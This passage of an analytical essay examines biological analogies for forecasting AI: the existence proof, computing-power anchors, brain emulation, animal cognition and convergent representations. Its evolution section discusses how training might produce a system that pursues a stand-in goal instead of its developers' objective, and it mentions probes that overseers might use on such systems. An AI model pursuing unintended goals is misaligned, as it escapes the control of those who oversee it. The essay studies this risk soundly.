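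The blog post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* gives a different account, in which the Wright brothers spent a long time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built new gliders before they built an aeroplane. Kokotajlo thinks such insight determined who flew first, but not in which decade. One case can't settle this, because engines and knowledge of gliding were improving over the same years, and either could have determined when flight became possible. He calls the case weak evidence and would like someone to study other inventions with obvious biological counterparts.

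The comparison with neural networks is weaker still, because we have no equivalent of aerodynamics to show that size and training time are the variables that matter. Kokotajlo admits that he doesn't argue that they are, but he points out that larger networks have reliably done better and that spare capacity makes the designer's job easier. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown with an engine a hundred times stronger, but someone with such an engine could have got a much cruder design into the air.

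Kokotajlo is more convincing when he answers the common argument that advanced AI must be far off because the brain has some important property X that nobody knows how to give a machine. He replies that the brain would be full of such properties even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same job. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, and a longer childhood gives an animal more time to be eaten. Natural selection therefore favours intricate ways to save energy, space and time that engineers with a large power supply can do without.

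Suppose the chance of finding an intricate brain is 1 if only intricate designs can think, and 0.95 if large simple ones can too. By Bayes's rule, finding an intricate brain then multiplies the odds that only intricate designs can think by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is hardly any evidence. The 0.95 is made up, and someone who thinks evolution would have found the simple design if it worked should use a lower figure.

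A sceptic has to show that advanced AI needs some property X, and that developers won't find X soon after they can train large enough networks for long enough. Kokotajlo tries this with the ability to learn from little data. On this argument, AI would need that ability to run a company or lead an army, because those jobs offer few examples to learn from and mistakes do serious harm. Decades of research haven't closed the gap with people, and the trend might show that larger networks will still be behind. Kokotajlo considers this a good argument, though he had not checked its factual claims and thought some of them false. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would need a bird's energy efficiency.

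### The existence proof, premise by premise

An *existence proof* is an actual case that shows something to be possible. For general intelligence it goes as follows:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems.
3. Engineers can, in principle, reproduce what such a physical system does.
4. Artificial general intelligence is therefore possible.

People who expect little of today's machines can accept this argument, because it does not require brains to resemble those machines. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that the data-driven approach to AI is wrong and that the field lacks theory. It still starts by assuming that humans have general intelligence and that other general intelligences, including artificial ones, are possible in principle.

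*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) rejects the first premise, arguing that there are tasks no human could learn. It quotes Yann LeCun as saying that even human intelligence is very specialised. His example is the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. The brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points, and a person whose fibres were shuffled would probably never learn to see. LeCun may well be right, but the objection changes only the wording of the conclusion. If "general" means "as broad as a human being", the argument still holds, and a machine with that breadth is enough to concern forecasters. *Human ≠ AGI* even expects a truly general machine to do things that no human can.

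Someone who believes that thinking takes place in an immaterial soul will reject the second premise. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts it but disputes the third premise as it applies to computers. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he argues that no computer program can carry out human thought. He relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a true sentence that the rules cannot prove.

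Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives Penrose's version of the argument, taken from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Suppose a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning it never proves anything false, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is then also sound. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though it was supposed to prove everything I can work out from those assumptions. Therefore no formal system captures my reasoning.

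The weak step is "I know that my reasoning is sound". Mathematicians make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out that a fallible reasoner is a machine. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers the argument more interesting than an older one in the same book, but traces the contradiction to this assumption, which causes problems whether or not the mind is a computer. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls this line of reasoning "a thoroughly dead horse". It also distinguishes the argument from Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's speculation that the brain works as a quantum computer, which depends on other evidence.

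Even if Penrose were right, artificial minds would still be possible. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995) summarises his position as the claim that nobody can build one without new physics. Engineers who had that physics could presumably use it, as he thinks the brain does. His argument also concerns the ability to see that certain mathematical sentences are true, and a machine could lack that ability and still break into a power grid.

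### Whether machines can learn to be human-like from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) objects to the third premise on the grounds that something possible in principle can still be infeasible in practice. The paper grants that human thought may be a form of computation, but claims to have proved that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour.

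Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with ideal data and any learning method, present or future. She sees pairs of situations and human responses and must find a program of limited size that responds acceptably to situations in general. If people would give 10 out of 1,000 possible responses to a situation, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and her program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. She is also allowed to fail to find such a program on most attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task intractable, meaning that the time or data it takes grows astronomically with the complexity of the situations.

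The proof connects her task to a different one, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. In Hirahara's problem, the solver receives examples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, with a guarantee that either a short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than guessing. The solver must determine which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat guessing would mean that the first case was true, and repeated failure would point to the second. She could then solve Hirahara's problem quickly. Because that problem is intractable, her fast learning method can't exist.

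Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The proof requires a method that learns from Hirahara's examples, which can come from almost any source, but Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make legal moves. A method that exploits such structure could learn from human behaviour and still fail on Hirahara's examples, so no contradiction follows. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to sort bright pictures from dark ones, which is a trivial task.

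Defenders of the proof might reply that people can follow almost any procedure, including encryption, so human behaviour contains patterns nobody can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people do such things with pen and paper. Learning gets easier if the data include their written working, and a failure to learn without it is little evidence about intelligence. He claims only that the proof leaves open whether human-like behaviour is learnable. His reply seems decisive against the theorem as van Rooij and colleagues apply it. They did prove that some sources look learnable but can't be learned by any fast method, though this was roughly known already.

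Language models predict human text far better than chance, but that doesn't refute the theorem, because intractability is about how fast difficulty grows as problems get larger. For the same reason, the theorem implies little about a system of any given size. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this complaint about complexity theory in general, because the field mostly describes fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. A dangerous system also doesn't need to be human-like, just as chess programs don't need to play like humans to beat all of them.

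*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses the existence of human language to challenge claims that no physical process can produce language users without astronomical effort. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced them. If such claims are right, then either our standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong or something extremely improbable happened here. This is a good answer to anyone who says that nature can't produce such minds efficiently. It is a weaker answer to van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem is about learning from samples of behaviour, because nature didn't produce the first speakers by training them on recordings of earlier ones. Guerzhoy also finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments depend on whether a language model can learn enough from a feasible amount of data. A child can, but starts with an inherited brain,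 and nobody knows how much that inheritance contributes.

The existence proof survives these objections, but it shows only that a machine with the brain's abilities is possible. It was equally strong in 1956, when AI research began, so it can't be used to predict when one will be built. It doesn't favour any one architecture, because a machine could do what the brain does by quite different means, just as aircraft fly differently from birds. It also doesn't show what goals the machine would have. In the sum over designs, it is a reason to think that some design will work, but the weight on each design, and how dangerous that design would be if built, must be estimated from other evidence.

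### Using the brain to estimate computing power

Forecasters have tried to use the amount of computation the brain does to predict when AI could match it. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. One of his methods counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Each passes on average between 0.1 and 1 signal a second, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

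Carlsmith also compared artificial vision systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and considered how much computation physics allows with the brain's energy supply. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, which he stressed might be very hard to write. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

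His colleague Ajeya Cotra used such figures the same year to forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation training might take under several hypotheses, which she called *biological anchors*. The smallest anchor is the computation a brain does while a child grows up. The largest, around 10^41 operations, is the computation all nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to the anchors in between, which assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain and estimate its training from the way machine learning scales. She then projected when developers could afford each amount, and got a median date of about 2050.

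The arithmetic for the cheapest anchor is short. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so

10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computation was used to train well-known AI models. As of September 2025, its largest published estimate was about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4, which is 500 times the lifetime figure. Carlsmith's range puts a lifetime between 10^22 and 10^26 operations, so Grok 4's training could have used anywhere from 5 to 50,000 times as much computation as a lifetime. If the brain needs 10^21 operations a second, the training used only 1/2,000 as much as a lifetime.

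If the central estimate is roughly right, too little arithmetic in training doesn't explain why today's models fall short of an adult human. That doesn't mean they should match an adult, because they use the arithmetic differently. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a network with a trillion weights trained on 80 trillion tokens of text would use about 5 × 10^26 operations. A brain has at least a hundred times as many synapses as that network has weights, but nobody hears or reads more than a tiny fraction of that text. Kokotajlo's milestone is a network as big as a brain, trained for as long as a lifetime, and training can reach a large total of operations by meeting only the second condition. He deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, so it is hard to say whether developers have reached the milestone or when his optimist's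 "few years" run out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Matching the brain's computation matters only if the machine uses it as effectively, and there's no reason why it should. One program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion by performing a billion additions, while another uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 and needs three operations. By Hesse's test, the amount of computation is a causally relevant similarity only when the method is held fixed, and here nobody knows the method.

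Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. On this view, if repeating evolution by brute force would produce intelligence, the date when somebody could afford to do it is a rough latest date for building intelligence. This is a fair defence of the anchors that require the most computation, but an upper bound of 10^41 operations is too high to constrain much.

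So far the forecast has been least accurate about algorithmic progress, which biology could not help estimate. Cotra expected computing power to grow quickly, and it did. The largest known training run took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, for GPT-3, and grew by a factor of about 1,700 in five years, or 4.4 times a year. But she assumed that better algorithms would take two or three years to halve the computation needed, a gain of about 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. Genewein and colleagues now put the gain at 3 times a year. In 2022, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. It is too early to judge that date, but a forecaster who uses the anchors today should take the rate of algorithmic progress from recent measurements.

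### Copying the brain's design

A machine that worked the way the brain does would make the analogy much stronger. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who defended the counting argument, described what such a machine might be like in a 2022 series on "brain-like AGI". He divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything it knows during life. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes with its circuits largely in place and produces hunger, pain, curiosity and the pleasure of company. In machine-learning terms, the smaller part provides the rewards, and the larger part learns to predict the world and plan how to get those rewards.

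On this picture, engineers could copy the learning part of the brain without copying the rewards. The machine would have something like a human's ability to learn and plan, but its drives would be whatever the engineers had written. The brain would be good evidence about what the machine could do, but almost no evidence about whether it would care for anyone. Byrnes considers this the dangerous case, because nobody knows which reward circuits make people kind or how to write them as code.

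His division is open to dispute. Kokotajlo quotes a writer who found that people with a background in neuroscience tend to think AGI will need many built-in biases taken from the brain, whereas OpenAI seemed to bet on networks that start from random weights. If much of the cortex's competence is inborn, engineers would have more to copy, and brain-like AI would take longer. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of superintelligence, and argued in 2025 that a brain-like successor might need surprisingly little computing power. A forecaster who agrees should put part of her catch-all weight on brain-like AI, because its key algorithm doesn't exist yet.

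### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

A brain emulation would copy one particular brain without first working out the theory. Scanning has made real progress. The fruit fly map mentioned earlier, which a large consortium published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 another consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with roughly half a billion synapses, together with recordings of activity in many of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

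The roundworm *C. elegans* shows why a wiring diagram isn't enough to simulate a nervous system. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces the worm's full behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to.

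A brain's wiring diagram is like a circuit diagram that shows the connections but leaves out most of the component values. It gives little information about how strongly a synapse acts, how a neuron responds over time, which chemicals are currently changing the neuron's behaviour, or how its connections change as the animal learns. An emulation needs all of this information, and without the last part the copy could not keep learning.

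Modellers can sometimes fill in what a wiring diagram leaves out. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole fly brain using its wiring, a guess at which connections excite and which inhibit, and the same simple equation for every neuron. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly identified neurons involved in feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. Many of its simulated neurons then behaved like the real ones. These results suggest that wiring carries more information than research on the worm had led people to fear, at least for quick reactions to a stimulus. Neither model learns from experience as a fly does or covers more than a small part of what flies do.

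A model can also reproduce behaviour without anyone understanding how. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argues that connecting brain measurements with behaviour may run into barriers of computational complexity, which could make it impossible to fully reduce one to the other. That would be a bigger problem for Byrnes's programme, which depends on finding the principles, than for emulation, which depends on accurate copying. But if an emulation fails, people who don't understand the brain they copied have no easy way to tell which missing detail caused the failure.

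A working brain emulation would be unusual among AI designs because the brain would be evidence about the machine's goals as well as its abilities. The copy would start with the drives and memories of the person whose brain was scanned. But people could also speed it up, edit it and duplicate it, and nobody knows what a human mind would do under those conditions.

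## What evolution and animal minds show about other minds

Evolution produced the human brain without any understanding of how brains work, which suggests to some people that engineers, who can plan ahead, will build a comparable mind fairly soon. Others see a warning that an AI may not pursue the goal it was trained for, because natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants and yet produced people who use contraception. Evolution has also produced eyes and wings many times over, which raises the question of whether AI developers will keep arriving at the same kind of mind. Each of these inferences needs its own evidence, because any of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

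### From evolution's success to the engineer's chances

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, people can probably do it too before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer by breeding programs and keeping the ones that do best.

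They estimated how much computing power the rerun would need. The world has about 10^19 insects, and giving each of them a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons makes 10^24. Other animals bring the total to perhaps 10^25. A simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running everything a billion times faster:

10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations a second × 10^9 = 10^37 operations a second

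Over a year this comes to about 3 × 10^44 operations, or 6 × 10^17 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Shulman and Bostrom put the requirement at 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the neurons are. By their own inputs, though, the low end should be about 10^34.

Engineers could skip much of this work. Much of evolution's selection went into things like immune systems, and it often selected against intelligence because of the drawbacks of a bigger brain. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether skipping this work would cut the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that the reduction would be enough. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, writes that simulating evolution doesn't necessarily teach anyone why the resulting design works. So even a successful simulation might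 produce a machine that its overseers understand no better than a brain.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions of the argument assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence. Suppose only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as we do, and nobody on the other planets would be around to report a failure. This is an *observation selection effect*, because we can only see evidence from cases where somebody exists to see it.

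Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In an example Shulman and Bostrom use, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by the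 same factor, so the two become equally likely.

The two assumptions disagree about whether our existence shows that intelligence evolves easily. Under self-sampling, if we compare ourselves with all intelligent beings that evolved, our existence is no evidence either way, because every such being finds that evolution succeeded on its planet. Under self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains vastly more beings like us. Someone who accepts this should remain almost as confident even if biologists found evidence against it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Self-indication also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. A forecast about AI shouldn't depend on a principle with these consequences.

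A forecaster who distrusts self-indication needs evidence that she wasn't bound to see. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation, which human ancestors didn't need. Suppose it evolves either on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them. Finding it here makes the second hypothesis 100 times more probable relative to the first. Clever animals outside the human line of descent are also evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because we would be here whether or not they were clever.

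### What crows, apes and octopuses can do

Our ancestors split from those of crows about 300 million years ago and from those of octopuses at least 560 million years ago. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. If crows and octopuses have abilities like ours that this creature lacked, those abilities evolved separately, a process biologists call *convergent evolution*.

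Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, tested whether crows can prepare for a particular task. They taught the birds to get food from three devices, using a stick for a tube, a stone for a platform and a hook for a dispenser. In each trial, a crow looked at one baited device for a minute, then moved to a compartment where it couldn't see the device. Five minutes later it chose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it could return to the device.

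The crows practised this sequence only with the tube, so they had got the most food by using the stick. Four of the nine crows that started the training passed it. In the test, these four faced the other two devices, for which the stick was useless. Guessing would give two correct choices in ten. One crow made nine, two made seven each and one made three. Boeckle and colleagues think it unlikely that the crows relied on learned associations instead of foresight, but can't completely rule it out.

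Other experiments compare birds and apes more directly. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, gave seven crows tasks that required up to three tools, each used to reach the next. When Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call (2012), in *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*, repeated a similar crow experiment, chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos also used up to three tools in a row. But the apes strongly preferred the longest tool regardless of how far away the food was, which takes less thought than choosing a tool to suit the distance.

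Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, gave eight hand-raised ravens 15 tasks adapted from a test for apes and children. The young ravens performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans in tasks about quantities, causes, communication and learning from others. They also performed similarly in tasks grouped as "theory of mind" (understanding what others think), though this group included simply following someone's gaze.

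The evidence for octopuses and their relatives is thinner. In *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, three of nine animals learned to unscrew a cap to reach a shrimp. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues, 2021), cuttlefish would wait between 50 and 130 seconds for better food, and those that waited longer also did better at a task in which the rewarded signal was switched. According to the review *Time in mind*, cuttlefish remember where and under what conditions they learned something, although they have no hippocampus, the structure mammals use for such memories.

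### What a common ancestor could hide

Different kinds of thinking can produce similar behaviour. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that psychologists look for human abilities in other species and treat those abilities as independent of the body. They cite a classic test of whether babies understand that hidden objects still exist. A baby that fails the test can pass if an experimenter attaches weights to its arms, which suggests that the test measures more than whether the baby has the concept. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring, so an octopus may open a jar through a very different process from the one a person uses.

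In at least one case the resemblance extends beyond behaviour. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, but Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, describe a striking convergence between crows and primates in the circuits and molecules behind working memory, which holds information briefly while an animal uses it.

Common ancestry weakens the evidence in another way. Human, octopus and fly eyes differ greatly in structure, but all use related light-sensitive proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once, so the evolution of neurons might have required enormous luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman adds that the common ancestor may have happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend, in which case the intelligence of crows and octopuses would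 depend on the same piece of luck.

An invented example shows how much the animal evidence can change a forecast. A forecaster starts with a probability of 0.4 that human-level intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, split equally among four possible sources of difficulty: evolving the first nervous systems, getting from those to a crow's brain, getting from a crow's brain to ours, and background conditions such as geology. If the experiments rule out the second, she removes its 0.1 and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9. Her probability that human-level intelligence is extremely hard to evolve falls from 0.4 to 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

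We don't know how hard it is to evolve from crow-level to human-level intelligence, because humans are the only living species to have done it. The step might be hard, or the first species to make it might take over the niche and leave no room for another. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that intelligence required a few *hard steps*, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The timing of evolution on Earth gives some evidence about how many there were. On the rare planets where n such steps all happen in time, the probability that the last one comes within the first fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. On Earth, f is about 0.8. The probability of being this early is 0.8^7, or 0.21, with seven hard steps and about 0.01 with twenty, so it is very unlikely that there were hundreds.

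In this model, the hard steps are hundreds of millions of years apart, so more than one is unlikely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But even one could be a very hard problem for engineers.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that there were no hard steps and that complex life had to wait until the Earth's surface became suitable for it. They don't claim to have refuted Carter's model, and *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends it, partly because it gives a simple reason why we see no aliens. If Mills and colleagues are right, evolution needed less luck than Carter thought, and the case for easy intelligence is stronger.

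All this evidence belongs under the chance of success in the method that multiplies research effort, success and adoption. It modestly raises that chance for any design that gains its abilities through search or learning, but it doesn't favour one such design over another. It matters less than it did in 2012, because forecasters can now measure the progress of AI systems directly.

### From reproduction to contraception

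Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. It produced people who enjoy sex, which used to lead to children, but people now use contraception to have sex without having children. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, draws on this history to discuss AI training, which searches for a system that scores well on some objective. If the resulting system plans towards a goal of its own, that goal only has to produce high scores during training. Pursuing it may later stop serving the objective.

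The paper also explains why selection might favour a stand-in for the goal of spreading genes, such as a dislike of pain. A baby that dislikes pain can simply pull its foot away when it stubs its toe. If it cared only about spreading its genes, it would first have to work out how the stubbed toe affects its number of descendants.

Evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that wants another. But it is a single case, so it can't show how often this happens, and its lesson for AI depends on which part of AI development we compare with evolution.

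| Compared with evolution | Compared with the genome | Compared with a human life | What contraception warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | The network's weights | The finished system in use | The system pursues a stand-in goal when conditions change |
| Researchers' search over designs | The code, with its learning rule and rewards | One training run | The chosen rewards teach the system to want something nobody intended |
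| Nothing | Nothing | One training run | Nothing directly, and the evidence is how people acquire their values |

Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 against comparing evolution with a training run. In his view, evolution supplied the brain's learning algorithm and inborn rewards, both of which AI developers write, so a training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning. The size of the human genome supports this view. The genome holds about 6 billion bits (3 billion letters of 2 bits each), while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. With more than 16,000 synapses for every bit, the genome can't specify each synapse's strength individually, whereas training sets every weight in a network.

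Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the reply to the counting argument for scheming, compares our ancestors, who grew up without ice cream, with people today, who grow up eating it and learn to like it. In machine-learning terms, he argues, these are separate training runs with different data, so the modern taste for ice cream is not an example of a system being trained in one environment and then going wrong in another. For evidence about how training shapes goals, Pope would look at how a person's experiences and inborn rewards produce that person's values.

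These objections seem right about the mapping, but they remove only part of the worry. If developers choose the code and the rewards, they take evolution's place in the table's second row. Evolution's inborn rewards led people to values that don't track reproduction, and a developer's rewards may likewise lead an AI to goals she didn't intend. Byrnes himself worries about this. Biologists who know what natural selection favours also use contraception, which shows that understanding a designer's objective doesn't make anyone adopt it.

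Developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can inspect a system halfway through training, change its rewards and test it in new situations. Evolution couldn't have directly given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene, whereas a language model has at least some concept of what its developers want.

Jacob Cannell, another critic of the analogy, argued in 2023 that humans are a success by evolution's standard because there are eight billion of them. That is true so far, but a goal can match the objective for a very long time and then stop. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have too few children on average to keep the population steady.

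Some forecasters also infer from human history that AI abilities may suddenly leap ahead while the systems' good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope replies that humans advanced so quickly because culture let them pass on what they learned, whereas most of what earlier animals learned was lost when they died. AI training has no such bottleneck, because what a network learns stays in its weights. His reply applies better to today's models than to agents that keep learning after release and share what they learn, because such a collective could accumulate knowledge in a new way.

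Natural selection might also explain motives that people fear in machines. *The Selfish Machine* notes that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and produces altruism only under special conditions, so intelligent aliens might share our selfishness and hunger for power. Training doesn't make networks compete to reproduce, but a market in which firms keep copying whichever agents earn the most would be more like natural selection, whatever the agents' architecture.

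The evolutionary analogy is therefore little help in predicting which design developers will build. It helps in judging how dangerous each design would be, and it applies most directly to programs bred by artificial evolution. For a trained network, experiments like the coin experiment are better evidence because they use the training process that forecasters want to understand. Human learning within a lifetime provides billions of cases, while evolution provides only one, and those cases include both devoted parents and murderers. But all those people have roughly the same inborn rewards, which no AI system shares.

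### Whether different networks come to see the world alike

Octopuses and people separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image onto light-sensitive cells. Such convergence happens when a problem has few good solutions, and that cause could also operate in machines, as Hesse's test for analogies requires. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are coming to represent the world in the same way. They argue that pictures and text both reflect the same underlying reality, so networks that learn enough from either should form similar models of it.

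A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The numbers in two networks don't correspond to each other, so researchers compare the distances between points instead. Huh and colleagues gave about 1,000 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each captioned picture, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two lists shared. If a picture of a beach lies near pictures of boats and harbours, its caption should lie near their captions.

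Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, which means that fewer than two neighbours in ten were shared. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

Later work narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks can score higher on common similarity measures just because of their size, and that after correcting for this, the remaining agreement is mainly about near neighbours. In contrast, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found shared relations across the whole space, not just among near neighbours, but much weaker convergence when distances had to match more exactly. Two hand-drawn maps can similarly agree about which towns lie near each other but have quite different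 scales and distortions.

Researchers also disagree about why representations converge. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists two proposals. Training may favour simple representations, or few representations may be able to serve many tasks at once. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports the emphasis on tasks with a theorem, and concludes that representations can converge if the tasks are diverse enough, even when computing power is limited. Models may also converge because developers train them on much of the same internet, where people have already described the world in their own terms. This overlap in data weakens the evidence from convergence, much as common ancestry weakens the evidence from crows.

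The hypothesis has been tested least on designs unlike today's, which are the ones a forecaster most needs it for. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis's extension to world models as largely unexplored. Besides comparing neighbours, the paper uses *model stitching*, which connects part of one network to part of another and checks whether the combination still works. If stitching worked across very different designs, overseers might be able to adapt a probe built for one design to another. That would lower the conditional danger of systems that reason in internal states.

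Shared representations don't imply shared abilities. Two networks may represent a street map equally well even if only one can plan a route or remember it the next day. Abilities may still converge, as they did when different animals evolved to use tools, because customers pay for the same work whatever the machine's design.

Goals have even less reason to converge. Suppose developers train one system to win at chess and another to lose as quickly as possible to an opponent who is also trying to lose. Both need to know what every move does, but they use that knowledge for opposite ends. Cephalopods are a looser example. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes octopuses and their relatives as an independent origin of intelligence in animals that mostly live short, solitary lives. They became intelligent without the social life that apes have from birth.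 If convergence holds, a forecaster can assume that the designs she is considering will differ less in what they know about the world, but she still needs to estimate separately what each one will try to do.

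## Borrowed theories of mind, everyday and scientific

Most people guess what a machine will try to do by using the theory they already apply to each other. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, they say that it misunderstood the question or wanted to please. Forecasters also borrow more technical theories from AI researchers and psychologists. The people who developed these theories were thinking of humans or the programs of their day, so it is unclear how far the theories apply to a machine with a different design. But several of the theories led to predictions about AI that we can now check.

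### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires

Everyday psychology, which philosophers call *folk psychology*, explains what people do by what they believe, want, fear and understand. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that it is a theory with laws, much like a theory in physics. One law is that a person who wants something, and believes that an action she is able to take will bring it about, will take that action unless she has conflicting wishes or a better plan. We hardly notice using this law, but a familiar theory can still be false. Churchland built on Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that our idea of the mind is a kind of theory that we inherit from our culture. Sellars himself thought the theory was correct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Eliminative Materialism*.

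Churchland thinks folk psychology may be badly wrong. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a fielder runs to the right spot to catch a ball. It treats learning as storing and rearranging beliefs, so it can't explain how babies learn before they have language to put beliefs in. It has barely improved since Sophocles, and people have stopped applying it to the wind and the sea, which they once thought could be angry. It also doesn't connect with neuroscience the way chemistry connects with physics.

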